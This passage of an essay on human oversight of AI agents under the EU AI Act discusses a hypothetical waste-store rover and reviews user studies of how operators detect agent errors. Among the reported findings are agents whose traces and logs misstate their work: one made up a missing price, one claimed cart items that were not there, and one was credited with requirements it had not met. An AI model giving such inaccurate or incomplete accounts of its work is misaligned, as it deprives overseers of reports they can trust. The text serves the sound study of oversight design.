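The most obvious difficulty is that Article 14 requires the overseer to be able to interpret the system's *output*, and a plan inside the system may never become one. If the agent submits its plan for approval, the plan is an output, because the Act's definition of an AI system counts recommendations and decisions as outputs. The overseer must then be able to interpret the route "dock, A, C, B, dock". But a learned policy may output one drive at a time and have no written plan at all. On a literal reading, a provider could avoid having to make plans interpretable by never displaying any. That would be a strange result for an article about effective oversight. EU courts interpret laws by their purpose as well as their wording, but even that approach can't make every internal computation an output.

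A provider could also argue that limits and a stop button are enough. Article 14 allows providers to build in oversight measures, and a shield that tracks the risk of the whole run can prevent a dangerous combination of steps without showing anyone the plan. This objection is strong for harms that designers can define and calculate in advance, because a tested limit will usually be more reliable than a person, who can get tired, reading a list of drives.

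But a limit that works without the operator doesn't give her the abilities that the article lists, and it covers only the hazards that somebody has specified. A stop button also has weaknesses. The Act requires the system to halt "in a safe state", and whether the rover can do that depends on where it is and how much charge it has left. An aircraft can't stop in flight. A software agent may do its damage in a single irreversible action, such as sending a payment, before anyone can stop it. In all these cases, the operator needs some warning of what the system will do next to be able to use the button at all.

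The article's qualifications limit the argument further. Oversight has to be appropriate and proportionate, and a provider has to build measures into the system only if that is technically feasible. Showing four drives on a map is easy, but a coding agent can't list all its actions in advance, and researchers have no dependable way to extract a long plan from most neural networks. The provider must still make effective oversight possible, and could do so by requiring approval at shorter stages, restricting what the agent may do without permission, or using a planner that people can inspect. A long explanation could also increase the overreliance that the article is concerned about, if operators came to accept whatever was well presented.

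Article 14 doesn't require every high-risk agent to explain its whole plan, so the argument fails as a general rule. It is much more convincing to say that the operator needs information about later steps when their combination could cause harm, no tested limit covers that combination, and she could no longer intervene safely once the danger became visible. If the provider withheld that information, her oversight would be hard to describe as effective.

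She also doesn't need the whole plan then, only the steps up to the next safe stopping point, the limit those steps together approach, and the last moment at which she can step in. Suppose the rover has started with C and is about to drive to A with 10 units of charge. One message would be enough: "This drive will leave 7 units. Visiting B and returning to the dock will then take at least 8. Approve or change the route before the rover leaves C."

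## Whether explanations help operators catch errors

A warning such as "This drive will leave 7 units" helps only if the operator acts on it. An explanation can also contain a mistake, which is dangerous if the operator misses it. Many studies have tested explanations on people, but few have measured whether they caught more errors as a result.

### Understanding, trust, reliance and error detection

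| Outcome | What a study has to find out | Example from the waste store |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Can the person predict the agent's behaviour, or use what it told her? | She knows that C comes after A |
| Trust | Does she believe that the agent will succeed? | She expects a safe patrol |
| Appropriate reliance | Does she accept good plans and reject bad ones? | She approves the 11-unit route and refuses the 9-unit tour |
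| Error detection | Does she notice that something is wrong, and what it is? | She sees that the rover's map lacks a stack |

*Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026) measured a form of understanding. Participants looked for hidden treasure while seeing only part of a map, and those who received better directions took shorter paths. They did not have to judge whether the directions were true. The StarCraft study by Madumal and colleagues also measured understanding, and the rescue game used to test model reconciliation never required people to reject a dangerous route.

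An operator can score well on reliance without detecting any errors. If one plan in 100 is bad, an operator who approves every plan without reading it makes the right decision 99% of the time. *Overreliance* means accepting the agent's output when it is wrong, so a study needs a reasonable number of wrong outputs to measure it.

### Actions, reasons and predictions

The best-known account of what an agent should show its operator is *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory. Its model has one level of information for each part of situation awareness: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

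| Level | What the agent shows | What the rover could report at A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current goals, actions and plans | "I'm driving to C, then to B and the dock." |
| 2 | Its reasons | "The aisle to B passes within 0.5 metres of a stack." |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes and their uncertainty | "I expect to finish with 1 unit. Wheel slip could use 3 more." |

Only the third level tells the operator that the rover might not get home, which none of the laws and standards clearly requires.

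Researchers tested the model in two series of simulations. Autonomous Squad Member involved a ground robot that accompanies soldiers, and IMPACT involved an agent that helps one person direct several unmanned vehicles. According to Chen, Barnes and colleagues, operators consistently performed their tasks better when the agents were more transparent, and also considered those agents more trustworthy.

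These results are encouraging, and they come from work that resembles the rover operator's. But better task performance doesn't necessarily mean better error detection, since an operator may also improve by organising her own work around the agent's, and higher trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it.

Any mistake in the agent's model carries over to all three levels, as it does to a shield's explanations. If the stack is missing from the rover's map, the rover will report that it is driving from A to B, that the aisle is clear, and that it should finish with 3 units.

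### Approving a plan before it runs

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people judge an agent more accurately when they take part in its work. In the study, 248 people used an assistant that wrote a plan in numbered steps and then carried it out in a simulation. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, supervise each action, do both or do neither. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models.

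Three of the six tasks came with a flawed plan. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome, which also required them to detect errors. The table covers the two groups that couldn't edit plans, and a range gives the results for both.

| Task | Plan | People who distrusted it | Runs that ended correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | flawed | 11–20% | 0% |
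| Pay a credit card | flawed | 11–21% | 72–78% |
| Book a television repair | flawed | 3–10% | 42–44% |
| Change an alarm | good | 3–6% | 89–95% |
| Book flights | good | 13–16% | 91–98% |
| Plan a trip | good | 19% | 6–23% |

On average, about 13% of people distrusted a plan whether it was flawed or good, so their answers gave almost no information about which plans were flawed. Trusting the flawed credit card plan was partly excusable, because the assistant often completed the task anyway. But the currency plan put two transactions into one step, and the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. At least 80% of people trusted this plan, even though the tutorial had explained the rule.

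Editing plans raised the success rate for the currency task only from zero to between 10% and 13%. It also made good plans worse, lowering the success rate for the alarm task from 89–95% to 75–82%. People who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

The trip task shows why approving a plan isn't enough. The plan was good, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, supervising each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, but most people still let the wrong itinerary through.

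### Reviewing a finished run

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people who check an agent's work afterwards. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Microsoft's Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and produces a trace of its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots.

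In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once with the standard trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished run. A flowchart showed the steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. The specification also took the longest to review. Participants used each design on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

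For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full trace and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and used each interface for four of the answers. Hedges' g in the table is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations.

| | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
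| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The new interface seemed to help people find errors faster, but the 95% confidence interval for that effect runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so it may have made no difference. The effect on people's confidence is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88.

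The small rise in accuracy came from participants wrongly rejecting fewer correct answers, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the standard trace and the same number with the new interface. They wrongly rejected two correct answers with the standard trace and none with the new interface. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface.

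### How a reasonable process hides a faulty step

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often cited the agent's method as the reason. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". They were usually right that the plan was logical. To find the savings on aquarium passes, an agent should look up the ticket prices, add them and compare the total with the cost of a pass. But the plan reads the same whether the agent found the child's price or made it up, so people can't use it to tell whether the price is real.

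Suppose one rover patrol in 10 relies on a faulty clearance reading. A summary such as "measured the aisle, then drove through" looks reasonable on 95% of sound patrols and 90% of faulty ones. A reasonable summary therefore gives the operator almost no evidence, and should lower her estimate of a fault only from 10% to about 9.5%. Now suppose she instead sees the measurement beside a camera image, and the pair looks normal on 95% of sound patrols but only 20% of faulty ones. If the pair looks normal, her estimate should fall from 10% to about 2.3%, although the summary may feel just as reassuring.

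People also tend to check whatever is easiest to check. In the third study, many participants verified the arithmetic or compared the text with a screenshot but missed an error elsewhere in the run. The new interface's green ticks may have encouraged this. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got one. In the first study, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held two.

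An accurate trace can also omit important information, just as coding agents' reports cover only a fraction of their actions. Participants in the second study wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, and which other sources it might have used, but a list of completed actions seldom includes either.

### Choices that nobody asked for

An agent can also make a reasonable choice that is wrong for a particular person. The rover rates its two 11-unit tours equally and takes the one that visits B last. If the operator needs the reading from B before a meeting but hasn't mentioned this, the reverse tour would suit her much better. She can't ask for it if the rover doesn't tell her there was a choice.

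Pu, Cai and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto tested a side panel called Sidecar, which lists such choices while the agent is still working (*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, 2026). Sixteen people used agents to make short videos or build simple web applications, once with the panel and once without it. With the panel, they spent 13% of their waiting time away from the agent's tab, compared with 35% without it. Before the run finished, six of them discovered a choice they didn't want, and one realised that the agent was building the wrong kind of game in time to intervene.

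With the panel, the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. Many participants also said they watched the panel instead of the agent's code, so they might overlook anything the panel missed. Pu and colleagues measured attention and engagement, but not how many unwanted choices people overlooked.

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), a University of Washington study, measured reliance more directly. Forty-eight people with some training in statistics estimated the answers to two research questions, including whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, then saw the results of data analyses and estimated again. Experts had designed nine defensible analyses for each question, with results ranging from positive to negative. For one question, each person saw only the analysis with the lowest or highest result. For the other,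 they saw three analyses or all nine.

People who saw several analyses gave less weight to the extreme results. The weight fell by 0.28 on a scale from 0 (ignoring a result) to 1 (adopting it completely), an effect size of −0.63. They also took 138 seconds longer and found the task harder. Only six of the 48 people suggested a specific alternative when the researchers asked what they would try next, so alternatives evidently have to be on the screen. Showing nine analyses instead of three had only a modest further effect.

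The design probably exaggerates the benefit, because in real use a single result would not always be the most extreme one available. The study also measured overreliance on defensible results, so it doesn't show whether alternatives help people notice a wrong one.

Experts are open to the same influence. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial in which 50 practitioners of causal analysis worked with a coding agent. For each of four decisions, the agent made the best honest case for one of two defensible options, chosen at random. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

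Neither option was wrong, so this deference wasn't a failure to catch errors. But it does mean the reasons an operator gives are weak evidence that she checked a plan. If she writes "approved because the A–C aisle is wide enough", she may have looked at the camera, or she may be repeating the rover's explanation.

### How much detail an operator has time for

Participants in the third Magentic-UI study took nearly four minutes on average to judge one answer. At that pace, an operator with five rovers that each submit a plan every 15 minutes would need more than 18 minutes to check each round of plans. A route of four drives is quicker to check than a web search, but the operator still can't examine every step of every patrol. Each alternative on her screen also leaves her less time for the other checks.

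In Zhou and colleagues' treasure hunt, people wrote more detailed directions when the map had many corridors and dead ends, where a wrong turn matters most, but not when the treasure was further away. This suggests that the rover should say little about open floor but, before it enters a narrow aisle, give the clearance, the remaining charge and the last safe stopping point.

Participants who used Sidecar valued suggestions about the agent's current work, but suggestions that looked further ahead added to their mental load. One said that "thinking one step ahead is comfortable". Yet operators also need warnings about dangers that arise only from a combination of later steps. The rover's software could reduce this conflict by adding up those steps itself and giving the operator one figure, such as the charge left at the dock, instead of a list of drives to work through.

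Designers can also make people stop and think. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists earlier designs that do this, including an interface that hides the AI's suggestion until the user has decided without it. An operator could accept this delay before the rover enters an aisle, but not when a drum is falling.

### From web tasks to a nuclear store

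These results don't transfer directly to safety-critical work. Some differences suggest that operators would catch more errors than the volunteers did, and others suggest they would catch fewer. A trained operator knows her site much better than a volunteer knows a museum's website, and she has more reason to be careful than someone earning a bonus of £0.05 for each correct result. Her questions are also better defined. Software can measure the rover's distance from the drums and show it on her screen beside the 1-metre limit, but it can't do the same for a question like "is this the best restaurant?"

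Other differences suggest that the studies overstate how well people catch agents' errors. In the third Magentic-UI study, half the answers were wrong, and participants knew their job was to judge them. They could also open a browser and do the task themselves, and many did. The rover's operator can't walk into the store to measure an aisle, and she may supervise hundreds of safe patrols before an unsafe one.

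Familiarity may not help either. In He and colleagues' study, people with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at telling correct results from incorrect ones. Most of the sessions with language-model agents lasted about an hour or less, so they can't show the effects of months of use. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI weakens the skills that oversight depends on. Their position paper draws on earlier research into automation and doesn't test operators of agents.

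Rare errors are hard to study realistically. If one patrol in 100 were faulty, participants would have to review 2,400 patrols to encounter 24 errors, the number used to test each interface in the Magentic-UI study. At the same pace, that would take about 150 hours. Researchers therefore make errors far more common than they are in practice, which keeps participants unusually alert.

The waste store could instead occasionally insert a simulated patrol with a known fault into the operator's ordinary shifts. The fault might be a missing stack or a route that leaves too little charge to return. The site would record whether she stopped the patrol, whether she identified the fault, how long she took and how many sound patrols she stopped by mistake. If it then changed the rover's explanations and repeated the test, it would learn whether the new explanations helped her catch errors or only made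 her more confident.
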